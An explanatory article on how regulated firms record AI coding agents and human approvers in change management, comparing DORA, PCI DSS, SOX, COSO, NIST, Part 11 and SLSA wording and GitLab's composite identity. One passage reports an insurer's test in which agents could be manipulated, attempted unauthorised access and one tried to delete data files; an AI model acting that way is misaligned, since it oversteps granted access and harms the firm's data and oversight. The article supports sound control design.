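# Recording both the AI agent that wrote a code change and the human who approved it: change management and segregation of duties in regulated firms

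## How software changes are controlled, and where an AI agent enters

Change management is the procedure by which a firm requests, writes, tests, approves, deploys and documents changes to its computer systems. Banks and other regulated firms combine it with segregation of duties, the rule that no single person may carry out all the steps of a sensitive process, such as writing a change and approving it. To check whether a firm followed the rule, an auditor looks in its records for who requested, wrote, approved and deployed each change. Apart from the occasional script, these used to be people.

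AI coding agents have complicated this. An agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, edits the code, runs the tests and submits the result for review. When an agent writes a change, firms have to decide which names to record in which roles. Many want dual attribution, a record from which a reader can identify both the agent that wrote a change and the human who approved it.

### One change, from ticket to production

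Suppose a bank charges a 1.5 per cent fee on certain card payments and rounds every fee up to the next penny, so the fee on a £12.30 payment is 19 pence, although the exact figure is 18.45 pence. The product team wants to round to the nearest penny instead. Asha, a developer, will make the change. Ben, a colleague, will approve it, and Chen's release team will deploy it. For now, assume that Asha writes the code by hand.

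The change starts when somebody opens a ticket in a ticketing tool such as Jira or ServiceNow, setting out what should change and why. A manager then authorises the work. The ticket may be the only record of the business reason. Asha edits the code on her own machine and saves her edits as a commit, a snapshot of the files with a message, a date and some names attached. Git, the program that nearly all developers use to track versions of code, creates the commit before any server at the bank has a copy. She then pushes the commit, which uploads it to the bank's shared repository on a platform such as GitHub or GitLab.

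On the platform, Asha opens a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request), which is a proposal to merge a set of commits into a protected branch. Here, that branch holds the code from which the bank builds its live systems. The pull request starts the build pipeline, a separate system that compiles the code, runs the tests and logs each run. Ben compares the old code with the new, may leave a comment, and approves the change, and the platform stores his review. Somebody, often Asha, then merges the pull request, and the platform records that too. Chen's team releases the new version to production, the systems that charge real customers, and the deployment tool logs the version, the time and the account that released it. A careful bank makes Asha put the ticket number in her commit message or pull request, because otherwise an auditor has to guess which ticket the code belongs to.

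GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* describes the pull request as both an audit log and a governance layer, with a merge button that stayed disabled until another developer had approved. Whether merging is blocked depends on how a firm configures the required-approvals rule, which prevents a merge until the platform has recorded a set number of eligible approvals. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) reviewed the documentation of four coding agents and of GitHub's own controls, one workflow event at a time. They class this rule as off until an administrator turns it on, but they inferred this from the wording because the documentation does not state the default.

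The records also last for different lengths of time. Farrag and Saber found no stated expiry for commits, pull requests or merges. But GitHub's audit log keeps entries for submitted reviews for 180 days and Git events, including pushes, for seven days. An auditor who examines a March change the following January will find the commit and the pull request, but will find the log entries only if the bank copied them elsewhere.

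GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the manual auditors use to examine US federal agencies' information systems, describes much the same sequence: authorise the change, document it, test it and have someone independent review it. Organisations fall short of this even without AI. The Florida Auditor General's *Florida Accounting Information Resource Subsystem (FLAIR) and Selected Information Technology General Controls* (2026) found that the state's Department of Financial Services needed better controls to ensure that every change to its accounting programs was authorised, tested, reviewed and approved before production.

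### Whose name is on the change

A code change involves at least six identities. People tend to speak of "the author" as if there were only one because, when Asha writes, commits, pushes and opens the pull request, four separate fields hold her name.

| Identity | Whom it refers to | Where it sits | Free text or authenticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git author | Whoever wrote the change | In the commit | Free text |
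| Git committer | Whoever last applied the change | In the commit | Free text, though a signature can back it |
| Pusher | The account that uploaded the commit | Platform logs | Authenticated |
| Pull request author | The account that opened the pull request | Platform | Authenticated |
| Approver | The account that submitted the approving review | Platform | Authenticated |
| Deployer | The account that released the new version | Deployment tool or pipeline | Authenticated, but often a shared account |

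The distinction between author and committer comes from projects where one person writes a change and another commits it. In the example in Git's *Viewing the Commit History*, an outsider who sends a patch to a project is the author, and the core member who applies it is the committer. The Linux kernel still works this way, with patches arriving by email and only a few people able to commit them, but at a bank the author and committer fields usually name the same person.

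Neither field proves anything by itself. Git fills both from settings on the developer's own machine, and its configuration manual lists environment variables that override those settings. The manual lists a separate option for authentication credentials. Asha could type Ben's name and email address into the author field, and Git would accept them. GitHub then matches the author's email address to a user account and links the commit to that person's profile (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025, *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*), so an unverified name looks verified.

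Unlike committing, pushing code to the platform requires Asha to authenticate with a key or a token, so the platform can identify the account used. Opening or approving a pull request also requires authentication. Auditors care about this because of what GAO calls nonrepudiation, which is protection against someone falsely denying an action. Ben will have more trouble denying an approval that came from his own login than a commit that merely carries his name.

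Commit signing closes part of the gap. A developer signs a commit with a private key, and GitHub shows a "Verified" badge if the signature checks out. GitHub's *Using a verified email address in your GPG key* explains that the key is checked against the committer's email address, and the author's address can be someone else's. So Asha could sign a commit as committer, list Ben as its author and still get the badge. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* says that if Ben has switched on an optional setting called vigilant mode, such a commit is marked "Partially verified" instead, because the signature does not guarantee that he consented.

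Signing is also rare where it has been measured. Holtgrave and colleagues found that 95.4 per cent of contributors to some 50,000 heavily used open-source projects had never signed a commit. This figure reflects developers' habits and is weak evidence about banks, which can refuse unsigned commits on their protected branches.

An authenticated name shows only which account acted. Deployments commonly run under a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. The deployment record then includes Chen's name only if the tool also requires a named person to release the deployment. GitHub offers this step, but a firm has to set it up.

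### Why the rule wants two people

Segregation of duties has two purposes, usually cited together. Doxey (2020), in *Why is Segregation of Duties (SoD) Important?*, writes that it makes deliberate fraud harder, because two or more people must collude, and makes innocent errors much more likely to be found. Head Start's *Management Minute*, a US government training page on handling federal funds, states that it is "more difficult to get a group of people to agree to a crime". GAO reasons that errors and wrongful acts are both less likely to go unnoticed when duties are split, because each party's work is a check on the other's.

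Having a second person approve code can guard against both fraud and mistakes. Suppose Asha writes code that takes the fractions of a penny off each fee and sends them to an account she controls, where they add up over millions of payments. If Ben has to approve the change, she needs him either to join in or to miss it. Now suppose Asha is honest, but her new rule mistakenly rounds refunds as well as charges, so some customers get back a penny less than they paid. Ben may catch that because he comes to the code without her assumptions.

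To guard against fraud, the second party must be independent. Ben must be someone Asha does not control, who could refuse her or report her. Catching errors requires a fresh and competent reading. Asha would probably catch some mistakes if she reread her own code on Monday morning, but this would not stop her from committing fraud. Much of the disagreement about agents arises because writers have different purposes in mind and often don't state them.

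Chen's team is there mainly to provide independence. If Asha could put code into production directly, Ben's approval would be optional. The accounting firm KPMG lists poor change management among the causes of material weaknesses, which are failures in financial controls serious enough that a large misstatement in a company's accounts could go undetected. It notes that often the company has not separated access to development from access to production.

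### The agent does the writing

If Asha asks an AI agent for the new rounding rule, in a sentence or two, instead of writing it herself, the agent edits the code, runs the tests and opens the pull request. Ben still approves it and Chen's team still deploys it. Asha is now the requester, the person who asked the agent for the change.

Arrangements like this are now common. *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, published by GitHub, reports that the company's Copilot tool has carried out more than 60 million code reviews, a tenfold rise in less than a year, and that more than one in five code reviews on the platform now involve an agent. These figures come from the company that sells the tool, cover all of GitHub and not just regulated firms, and do not measure how much code agents write. GitHub gives no count for that, but says one developer can start a dozen agent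 sessions before lunch. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes the effect on a team at Google, where code now arrives faster than people can review it.

The fee change looks fine when Ben takes part, because two humans are involved and the only open question is whether the record shows the agent. But if Ben is on holiday and the change has to go out tonight, Asha is the only human involved. The pull request lists the agent as its author. If Asha reads the code line by line and finds nothing wrong, may she approve it?

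On a literal reading of the rule, Asha may approve the code, because the agent is the author and she is someone else. Her review can catch some errors, since she did not write the code and reads it more or less fresh. She would still miss mistakes that began in her own instructions. If she forgot about refunds when she made the request, she will probably forget about them again when she reads the result. The arrangement is much weaker as a guard against fraud. Asha could ask the agent for penny-shaving code and, if it complied, approve the code herself. The record would show two names, but she would not have to fool or recruit a second person to get the code into the protected branch. Chen's team comes later, but a release team usually checks that an approval exists and does not read the code again.

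How the agent logs in determines whether this question arises. Farrag and Saber document several login arrangements in current products, each of which records a different name.

The agent may work under Asha's own login. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally runs on the developer's machine, so its commits go out under her account. Asha is then the author of the pull request on GitHub, which does not let people approve pull requests they opened themselves, so the bank still gets its second person. By default, Claude Code adds a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message, that names the model as co-author. Three separate settings can together remove every trace of the agent, and the bank may then have no sign that a machine wrote the code.

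The agent may instead have a bot account from its vendor. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author, and each commit message links to a log of the agent's session. Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, also commits under its own bot account. These accounts make the agent's involvement visible, but a rule that only compares the pull request's author with its approver still lets Asha approve a change she requested, because the two accounts are different. GitHub prevents this for its own agent by barring the requester from approving, but a bank that connects another agent cannot assume the same protection.

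A firm can also give the agent a service account. Cursor, whose code editor comes with agents, lets a team take joint ownership of an automation, which then acts through the team's shared service account. An auditor can trace that account's name to the team, but needs another record, such as the ticket or the agent's session log, to trace the change to Asha.

In the last arrangement, nobody prompts the agent. Suppose Asha set up an automation in April that checks the fee code every night and fixes what it finds, and one night in November it opens a pull request. GitHub attributes the pull request to the automation's creator, so it carries Asha's name and she is not allowed to approve it. A personal automation in Cursor likewise runs under the login of whoever configured it, until a team takes it over. In both products, the person named on the record made a general decision months earlier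 and may never have seen this particular change. If Asha has since moved to another department, the bank has to decide whether she still counts as the requester and, if she does not, whether the change has a requester at all.

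## What the rules say about who may write and who may approve

Suppose Asha asks an agent to write the new fee rule, reads the result and approves it herself. Whether she has broken a rule depends on which one applies to the bank, and often on a single noun in it. Some rules require an "individual" other than the author. Others divide the work between "functions", or put the whole duty on the "entity", meaning the firm. When people wrote all the changes, the noun rarely mattered because in practice every version required two people. It matters now because an agent, which is neither an individual nor an employee, can write a change and carry out a function.

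A bank like Asha's may have to follow several sets of rules at once: the card industry's standard because it handles card payments, EU law if it has a subsidiary in Dublin, and US securities law if its shares trade in New York. Most of these rules were written with people and ordinary automation in mind, so applying them to an AI agent takes some inference.

### Functions, in EU financial law

EU law is the clearest on Asha's question. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) supplies much of the detail. Under Article 17, which applies to all changes to software, hardware and security settings, a firm must have mechanisms that keep "the functions that approve changes" independent of "the functions responsible for requesting and implementing those changes".

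Asha may not approve the change even if the agent wrote all of it, because Article 17 requires approval to be independent of "requesting" a change as well as implementing it. The drafters probably had in mind requests like the product team's tickets, not prompts to an agent. But the bank does not need to decide whether Asha's prompt counts as requesting the change or implementing it, since she may not approve it in either case. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, gives the purpose as preventing conflicts of interest and ensuring that changes are "evaluated objectively". That concern applies to Asha because she has as much stake in the change as if she had written it herself.

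"Function" is vaguer, and Article 17 does not define it. If it means a department, even Ben may be the wrong approver, because he and Asha both develop software, and the approval would have to come from Chen's release team or a separate committee. If it means a role taken on for a particular change, Ben can approve Asha's change today and she can approve his tomorrow. A platform's required-approvals rule fits the second reading better, because in its basic form it counts approvals from eligible accounts regardless of department. "Function" also doesn't necessarily refer to people, so the word alone would not stop a bank from letting a second agent approve changes. The bank would still have to show that this agent was independent of Asha and of the agent she used.

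Article 17 also lets firms have procedures for emergency changes, which they document, reassess and approve after putting them into production. On the night when Ben is on holiday, the bank could release the new fee rule and have him approve it when he returned, provided it could justify calling a rounding rule an emergency, which seems doubtful. Asha's own approval would still not be enough, because the independence requirement covers all changes.

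The regulation requires independent approval of changes, but it does not say that a person must read the code. Article 16 calls for "source code reviews covering both static and dynamic testing", which means examining the code as written and testing it while it runs. Software tools can do both, and the article names no reviewer. A firm could therefore comply with Article 16 by running scanners, and the independent approver under Article 17 might look only at the scan results.

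The articles on identity leave more room for an agent. Article 20 requires firms to uniquely identify the "natural persons and systems" that access their information, and to give each member of staff a unique account. Article 21 requires firms to limit shared accounts and ensure that "users are identifiable for the actions performed in the ICT systems". An agent is a system in this sense, so a bank has a good reason to give it its own identity. Running an agent under Asha's login, or under a service account that a whole team shares, falls short of this.

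Supervisors do not always mention requesters when they summarise the rule. Aquilina (2026), in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, writes for Malta's financial regulator and encourages firms to maintain "separation of duties between approvers and implementers" when they make material changes. A bank that worked from this summary would have to decide whether Asha, who wrote no code, was an implementer. The regulation itself also covers requesters, so a bank that worked from its text would not have to settle that question. Aquilina mentions AI only as a new technology whose risks firms should assess.

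The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has covered AI at greater length but more generally. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, lists coding assistance among financial firms' uses of AI. The final version followed in October with 12 voluntary practices and, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), new material on agents and documentation. As DIGIT summarises them, the practices include clear responsibilities and human supervision in proportion to the risk and autonomy of each use. None of the 12 summaries specifically addresses code changes or who may approve them. The June paper also says that following the practices does not release a firm from its local legal duties, so Article 17 still binds a bank in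 the EU.

One of the Board's case studies is relevant to the two-person rule. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found in testing that its agents could be manipulated and could try to access systems without permission, and that one tried to delete data files. This was only one firm's test, but it is a reason not to treat an agent as an independent party who would refuse a dishonest request from Asha.

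### Individuals and authors, in the card industry

Firms that store, process or transmit payment card data must follow the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. Requirement 6.2.3.1, as reproduced on the reference site WithPCI, covers software that a firm develops for its own use or commissions. The reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know how to review code and write it securely. Management must also review and approve the change before release.

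Here the reviewer must be an individual, but the wording does not require the author to be one. If the agent is the author, Asha is an individual other than the author and may review the code, provided she has the skills. If the bank counts Asha as the author because she had the code written, Ben must review it instead. Unlike Article 17, the requirement has no separate word for a requester, so it leaves open which reading is right. "Originating" gives the stricter reading some support, since the change originated with Asha, but the phrase is undefined and more naturally means whoever first wrote the code.

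The lenient reading is less alarming than it looks because the standard requires management approval. According to a note in the standard, a person counts as management if the firm has formally made that person accountable for releases and the person is "neither the original code author nor the code reviewer". If the bank has given Chen this responsibility, Asha could review the agent's code, but Chen would have to approve its release, so a second human would still take part.

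Chen's approval may add little protection. Under the standard, management approves the fact that a review took place, which makes the process harder to bypass, but Chen can do that without reading any of the code. If Asha had asked the agent for code that skims fractions of a penny, Chen could truthfully confirm that a competent individual other than the author had reviewed it. There would be two names and a genuine approval on record, even though no one had read the code independently.

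Requirement 6.2.3.1 is also conditional. It applies when a firm reviews code manually, and the standard's guidance allows automated review or a mixture of the two. The rule requiring review by individuals other than the author would not apply to a bank that relied wholly on automated review. The requirement does not specify whether review by an AI agent is manual or automated, though "automated" is the more natural reading.

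Requirement 6.5 applies in either case. For every change to a production system, a firm must document the reason, the security impact and the approval by authorised parties. It must also test the change and have a way to return to a secure state. Roles and functions must be separated between production and the environments where developers work, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. "Parties" is broad enough to include Asha if the bank has authorised her. The separation of roles prevents her from releasing the change herself, which is the job of Chen's team, but it does not clearly prevent her from approving it. In a firm with few staff, one person may hold several roles if other procedures preserve accountability.

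The PCI Security Standards Council has published principles on AI that close some of these gaps. They are guidance, apart from a reminder that AI systems must meet the same PCI requirements as everything else. The Council advises firms not to let AI perform operations that need "the formal acceptance of responsibility", such as "management-level authorization or approvals", because an AI system is not a human individual and cannot take on responsibility. An agent therefore should not fill Chen's role. It is also a poor choice of "authorised party" under requirement 6.5, at least where no human also approves the change.

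The Council allows AI to write, test and deploy code, as long as the firm does not automate the whole chain without human oversight. An AI system may also supply information for an approval and act once a human has given it. For installing security patches, the human's approval may range from a blanket authorisation to a separate decision for each system, depending on the risk. Asha gave something close to a blanket authorisation in April when she set up the nightly check of the fee code. However, the Council's example is patches, and a patch from a software supplier differs from new code that an agent has just written.

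The principles also call for logs that let a firm trace an agent's actions, and for a human it can hold responsible for them. However large the team, "ultimate responsibility must come down to a single individual". The Council does not specify whether this should be Asha, who asked for the change; Ben, who approved it; or a manager who owns the agent. Making one of them accountable does not settle who may approve a change.

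Another of the Council's principles is that AI systems should have their own credentials, which a firm can track and revoke. This is sound advice, but it removes a safeguard. When the agent runs under Asha's login, she is barred from approving its change, and that bar disappears once the agent has its own credentials. A bank that follows the advice may have to add a rule against requesters approving the changes they asked for, to keep the separation it had before.

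### Sarbanes-Oxley and the missing prohibition

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's management to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also report on that control. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 does not mention developers or code, and it does not forbid the same person from writing and deploying code, although developers at listed companies often hear that it does.

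The duty to separate writing and approving arises lower down, and Asha's fees show how. A program calculates every fee, and the year's total goes into a figure in the bank's accounts. An auditor cannot recalculate millions of fees, but can check that the program gets a few of them right and rely on it to treat the others in the same way. That is reasonable only if nobody could have altered the program improperly in the meantime. Accountants call the controls that provide this assurance general IT controls. They govern changes to programs, access to them and the running of the computers. Uniqus' *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026), a consultancy's briefing for boards, describes them as the long-standing foundation of Sarbanes-Oxley compliance for technology.

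The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors, sets a standard called AS 2201 for audits of internal control. AS 2201 lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of an automated control, without repeating the whole test, if the general controls over program changes are effective and the auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since that test. If Asha can put code into production alone, the auditor loses much of the basis for relying on the earlier result and may report a deficiency. The severity of the deficiency depends on the bank's other controls.

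AS 2201 allows for small companies that have too few staff to fully segregate duties. The auditor then considers whether alternative controls achieve the same objective. For example, someone outside the development team might check every production change against the tickets each month. A flat legal prohibition would not allow such alternatives, so the common claim is wrong about the law, though it roughly describes what an auditor will expect of a large bank.

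AS 2201's closest term for the checker is "person". The auditor considers whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it effectively. Ben needs both to approve a change, whether Asha or an agent wrote the code. The standard has no term for the author of a code change, so the bank gains little by listing the agent as author. The auditor would look at whether the approval could catch an error or a fraud, and Asha's approval of her own request is a weak check against either.

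None of this wording mentions coding agents, and the PCAOB was still deciding on its priorities in 2026. CalCPA, the professional body for accountants in California, says older standards still largely govern AI in auditing, and reports that the Board asked for public comment after a new chairman took over early in the year. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported in May that dozens of letter writers wanted the Board to put AI near the top of its agenda. The pressure concerns AI and audit quality in general, and any rule on how a client's developers approve an agent's code would be a small part of it.

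COSO, a committee sponsored by five US accounting and auditing bodies, has given more specific advice. Most US companies use its 2013 framework for the assessment that section 404 requires. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies that framework to generative AI without replacing it. COSO released the guidance on 23 February, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026).

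COSO's list of the ways people use AI includes a case much like Asha's: "Human programmer uses GenAI to write code, which they then review." COSO gives this as an example of humans and AI working together and does not present the programmer's review as a sufficient control, so the example does not permit developers to approve their own changes. COSO leaves ordinary change management and segregation of duties in accounting systems to existing guidance, which it says remains necessary.

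COSO's own rule on segregation of duties supports the opposite conclusion. Firms should separate the ability to configure an AI system from "the authority to approve or review outputs". COSO also tells firms to treat prompts as governed configurations, with version histories and approval workflows. Together, these would bar Asha from approving code that she had prompted. That reading may be too strict for her one-off request, because a bank is unlikely to run an approval workflow for each sentence she types. It fits her nightly automation well, because version histories and approval workflows suit a standing instruction.

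COSO's advice that deployment pipelines should include "independent validation steps (human or automated) for AI-related changes" is similarly ambiguous. If those changes include any code that an agent writes, an automated check could take Ben's place. But the surrounding paragraph is about changes to the AI system itself, such as its model and settings, so it gives little support to a bank that wants to remove the human approver for the fee code.

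COSO gives more guidance on AI that does some of the checking. It says management relies on AI when it depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. An agent that only writes the fee code does not supply such evidence. If Ben approves the change solely because a second agent reported no problems, that report becomes part of the evidence, and the bank should keep a record of the prompt, configuration and model version. If Ben reads the code himself and treats the agent's report as a suggestion, COSO expects proportionately less evidence about the AI.

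COSO recommends matching the amount of human checking to the risk. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* extends this to segregation of duties, advising firms to set the level of review, approval and segregation according to the risk of each use. Under this approach, a bank might apply lighter controls to a corrected label on an internal web page than to a new way of calculating fees. An EU bank has less freedom to do this because Article 17 requires independent approval for all changes.

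### Entities, individuals and processes

Many technology suppliers give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under criterion CC8.1, which covers change management, "the entity" authorises, designs, develops, tests, approves and implements changes. The entity is the only actor mentioned, so the criterion by itself does not require two people, or even one identifiable person.

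The institute's explanatory notes go further, and since a 2022 revision have mentioned restricting a single user's ability to develop code and put it into production alone. A firm does not have to follow every note to meet the criterion. A great deal depends on how the firm describes its own control, because the accountant tests whether the firm did what it described. A supplier that has written "a developer other than the author approves each change" has the same problem as PCI DSS has with "originating code author". It can fix this by adding "or the person who requested it" after "the author".

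NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many private firms adopt. The controls use different terms for who acts. AC-5, on separation of duties, leaves the organisation to identify which duties of individuals to separate. Under CM-3, the organisation reviews and approves proposed changes and chooses a body, such as a committee, to oversee them. CM-5 restricts who can make changes to a system. An optional addition to CM-5 requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement changes to components the organisation selects. If a bank has adopted that addition for its fee system, Asha and an agent do not count as two individuals. Under the basic controls, much depends on whether the bank has listed requesting and approving as duties to separate.

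AU-10, on non-repudiation, has the wording that best fits an agent. It requires the organisation to have evidence that an individual, or a process acting on behalf of an individual, performed a given action. When Asha starts an agent, it is a process acting on her behalf, so a record that names only Asha or only the agent is incomplete. AU-10 does not determine who may approve a change, but under it a firm should be able to prove the link between the software and the person behind it.

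### One signature, one individual

Medicines regulation defines approval more strictly. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets the Food and Drug Administration's conditions for electronic records and signatures. Each electronic signature must be unique to one individual and may not be reused by or reassigned to anyone else. The firm must verify the individual's identity before issuing the signature. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

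Suppose Asha and Ben work for a drug manufacturer, and the agent has changed a program that calculates the weight of an ingredient. If the company's procedures call for a signed approval, Ben can sign but the agent cannot, because it is not an individual. A service account cannot sign for a team either. Clicking GitHub's approve button would probably not be enough on its own, because signatures that do not rely on biometrics need at least two components, such as a user name and password. Even when Ben signs several records in one sitting, he has to enter at least one component each time.

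Unlike the financial rules, Part 11 specifies who a signature belongs to but leaves the number of signatures to other rules and to the company's procedures. On its own, it would not stop Asha from signing the approval for code she had asked for, but it would make it very hard for her to say afterwards that the agent had approved it. Because the meaning of the signature is recorded with it, Asha could sign to take responsibility for the code without claiming to have written it, a distinction that a Git commit does not express well.

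### Two humans, by definition

*Source*, part of version 1.2 of the voluntary specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), defines its nouns, which avoids most of the ambiguity about them. It sets out four levels of assurance for source code. Level 1 requires version control. At Level 2, the platform preserves the history and issues attestations, which are signed, machine-readable statements about how software was made or checked. Level 3 adds technical controls that the platform enforces continuously, and Level 4 adds review by two parties.

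At Level 4, "two or more trusted persons" must agree to each change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is "a human who is authorized by the organization" to propose and approve changes. The definitions include only one role for software, the trusted robot, which is automation that an organisation authorises for explicitly defined contexts and may exempt from the two-party rule. Without such an exemption, an agent's agreement does not count as one of the two required.

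SLSA requires either that the uploader and the reviewer be two different trusted persons or that two different trusted persons review the change. If the agent uploads the fee change from its own account, the uploader is not a human, so the bank needs two reviewers, who can be Asha and Ben. Asha's review counts under SLSA, though it is never enough alone, whereas Article 17 keeps her out of the approval altogether. Under SLSA, the bank also does not have to decide whether she or the agent is the author.

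The requirement applies to the final revision. If Ben comments on how the code handles refunds and the agent pushes a correction, somebody has to review the correction too. This matters more with agents than with people, because an agent can respond to a comment within minutes, perhaps after Ben has approved the change and moved on.

The table compares the wording of these texts and applies it to Asha as the only human who approves the agent's change.

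| Text | Noun for the maker | Noun for the checker | Is Asha's approval enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA rules (European Commission), Article 17 | Functions that request and implement | Functions that approve | No |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 (WithPCI) | Originating code author | Individuals other than the author, and management | As the review, if the agent is the author; management must also approve |
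| PCI DSS 6.5 | None | Authorised parties | Possibly, but she may not also control the release |
| PCAOB AS 2201 | None | Person with authority and competence | Unlikely, unless other controls make up for it |
| SOC 2 CC8.1 | Entity | Entity | Depends on the firm's description of its own control |
| NIST AC-5 | Individuals | Individuals | Depends on which duties the organisation separates |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Individual, if anyone signs for authorship | Individual who signs | Part 11 does not set the number of signatures |
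| SLSA Level 4 | Uploader | Trusted persons, meaning humans | No |

All of these rules are harder to apply to the automation that Asha set up in April. For Article 17, the bank has to decide which function requested the change, although nobody asked for it that night. Asha's old team is the sensible choice, since it wanted the checks and owns the code. Under AU-10, the agent is a process acting on behalf of an individual, but that individual may have moved to another department months ago. SLSA does not depend on finding a requester, but it is also hard to apply if the platform records Asha as the uploader. Ben would then appear to be the second person to have looked at the change, although he is the only human who has.

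## Treating the person who prompted the agent as the author

Several of these rules stop authors from approving their own changes but leave open whether the author is Asha or the agent she used. One view is that Asha is the author, so the ordinary ban on self-approval applies to her and the bank needs Ben to approve the change, just as it would if she had typed the code. GitLab has built this view into its platform, and it does much of its design work in public, so readers can examine its reasons and its mistakes.

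### The argument that prompting is writing

GitLab offers agents that write code and open merge requests, its name for pull requests. A service account creates the commits, but *Composite identity*, GitLab's user documentation for these agents, gives three reasons for regarding the human as the author: the human directed the work, the account acted as "a proxy for the human user's intent", and, "from a compliance perspective", asking an AI system for code is "equivalent to writing the code yourself".

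GitLab adds that SOC 2, Sarbanes-Oxley and two security frameworks, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, typically prevent a user from both writing a change and approving it for production. The texts of Sarbanes-Oxley and SOC 2 don't flatly ban this, so for those two GitLab's description is closer to what auditors expect. Article 17 of the EU rules, which GitLab does not list, would support the view better because it expressly keeps people who request a change from approving it.

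Without the words "from a compliance perspective", it would be false to equate prompting the agent with writing the code. Asha typed two sentences about rounding. The agent chose which functions to change and how to round a fee of exactly half a penny, and she may not fully understand the result. But the equivalence holds up well where the aim is to prevent fraud, because if Asha wanted to skim pennies, asking an agent that complied would work as well as writing the code herself.

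This reasoning is weaker for honest mistakes, because Asha's own review could catch some of them. A firm that worried only about errors could reasonably count that review, but GitLab's approach does not count it as an approval. With Ben on holiday, the fee change therefore has to wait until he returns or the bank finds another approver.

Some firms go further and deny software any authorship. Yan Liu, a consultant at the security assessment firm atsec, describes the firm's policy in the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*. AI tools "shall not be used for authorship", and the human author is always responsible for their output. Employees must review that output in detail and put it through the same quality checks as other work. For important work, they should also document where they used AI and how they verified the result.

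Liu's reasons concern accuracy and confidentiality, and the policy as Liu describes it does not specify who may approve a colleague's code. The policy therefore supports only the part of GitLab's position that makes a person answerable for an agent's work as if it were their own. GitLab also records the agent as the author of the commit, whereas under atsec's policy a reader would learn of the AI only from the employee's notes.

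### One token for two parties

GitLab uses a composite identity, an access token that identifies both an agent's service account and the human who started the agent. A program sends an access token with each request instead of a password, and an ordinary token identifies only one account.

Suppose the bank uses GitLab and somebody turns on an agent for the project that holds the fee code. GitLab creates a service account for the agent and adds it to the project with the Developer role. When Asha starts the agent, GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account. The token's scopes limit what its holder may do, and one of them identifies Asha. If her user number is 123, that scope is `user:123`.

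The agent then works on a runner, a machine that carries out automated jobs, and sends the token with every request to GitLab, such as a request to fetch a ticket or open a merge request. GitLab allows the request only if both the service account and Asha have access. Even if Asha holds the more powerful Maintainer role, the agent has only a Developer's permissions.

This prevents Asha from using the agent to read files that are closed to her. It also prevents the agent from reading anything its own account cannot open, even if Asha can. GitLab (2025), the post that announced the feature, gives the example of a confidential issue that is open to a human but not to the agent's account. The agent may still have more access than a bank expects, because it can reach every project that its account has joined and Asha can enter, including those where she has never used it.

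A firm can let several agents share a service account, but GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity* warns that the same user might then appear to have both created and reviewed a merge request. If the firm has one agent write code and another comment on it, it should give them separate accounts.

The double check controls access but does not determine whose name goes on the change, because the token contains both names and GitLab could use either.

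### Which name goes in which field

GitLab decided separately who to name in each field. When Asha starts an agent and it pushes its commits directly with Git, the records look like this.

| Record | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Merge request author | Asha | She cannot approve, under the default settings |
| Git committer | Asha | She cannot approve, if the bank has turned on a further setting |
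| Git author | The agent's service account | A reader can see that an agent generated the code |
| Audit event author, since release 19.3 | The service account "on behalf of" Asha | A reader can see both parties |

GitLab generally attributes an action to the service account if the request was made with the agent's token. If Asha made the request herself and only involved the agent, for instance by assigning it as a reviewer, GitLab attributes the action to her. GitLab deliberately makes an exception for merge requests and treats Asha as the author of one she prompted the agent to create, for "compliance and segregation-of-duties reasons". If the service account were the author, Asha would count as a different user and could approve the change herself.

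This loophole existed before coding agents. GitLab's *Merge requests*, an issue that quotes a 2018 version of the card industry's rule on the "originating code author", describes how a project's maintainer can create a token with its own bot account. The maintainer pushes code and opens a merge request as the bot, then approves it from their own account. An agent with its own account makes this easier because Asha doesn't have to create the second identity herself.

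Putting Asha's name in the author field stops her from approving the change only if GitLab's "Prevent approval by merge request creator" setting is on, as it is by default. The database stores this setting in reverse, as `merge_requests_author_approval`, which defaults to false. But according to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, creators can override the setting by editing the approval rules on an individual merge request unless the firm blocks such edits, which are allowed by default. A bank that relied on the defaults would be trusting Asha not to change the rule that prevents her from approving.

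A second setting, "Prevent approvals by users who add commits", is off by default. When it is on, GitLab compares the committer's email address on each commit with the possible approvers' addresses. GitLab puts Asha in the committer field for this reason, even though the agent's account pushed the commit.

The second setting matters when somebody else opened the merge request. Suppose Ben opens one to correct the refund code, and Asha asks an agent to add a commit to it. Ben cannot approve the merge request because he is its author. Asha is only a committer, so by default she may approve it even though it contains code she prompted. With the setting on, she cannot, and the bank needs a third person to approve it.

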